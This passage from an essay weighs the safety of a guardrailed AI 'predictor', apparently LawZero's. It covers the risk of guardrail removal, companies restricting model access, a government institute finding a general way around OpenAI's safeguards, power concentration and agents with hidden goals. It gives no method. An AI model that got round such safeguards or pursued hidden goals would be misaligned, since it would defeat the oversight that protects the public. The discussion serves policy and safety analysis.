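Restricting access to the predictor can considerably reduce the chance that someone removes the guardrail. Suppose each organisation with a copy has an independent 1% chance per year of this happening. The chance that it happens at least once in a year is 9.6% with ten organisations and almost 100% with 1,000. The harm one unguarded copy could do would then depend on what the guarded copies could detect and prevent.

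Companies already restrict access to some abilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public that spring, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 but reserved risky cybersecurity requests for vetted users. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a general way around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Such restrictions make misuse harder but do not rule it out.

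Strict limits on access also give more power to whoever holds the remaining copies. Bengio now thinks an AI-supported dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He wants several countries to control advanced AI jointly, promise not to use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. That would require more than one trustworthy holder and would create more places where a guardrail could fail.

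Whether the predictor makes the world safer also depends on what people would build without it. If it replaces agents with hidden goals, or catches their harmful actions, it could reduce the danger even though some people misuse it. If it arrives late, it will have less effect on systems already in use and may mainly give their owners a better planner. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but a predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions.
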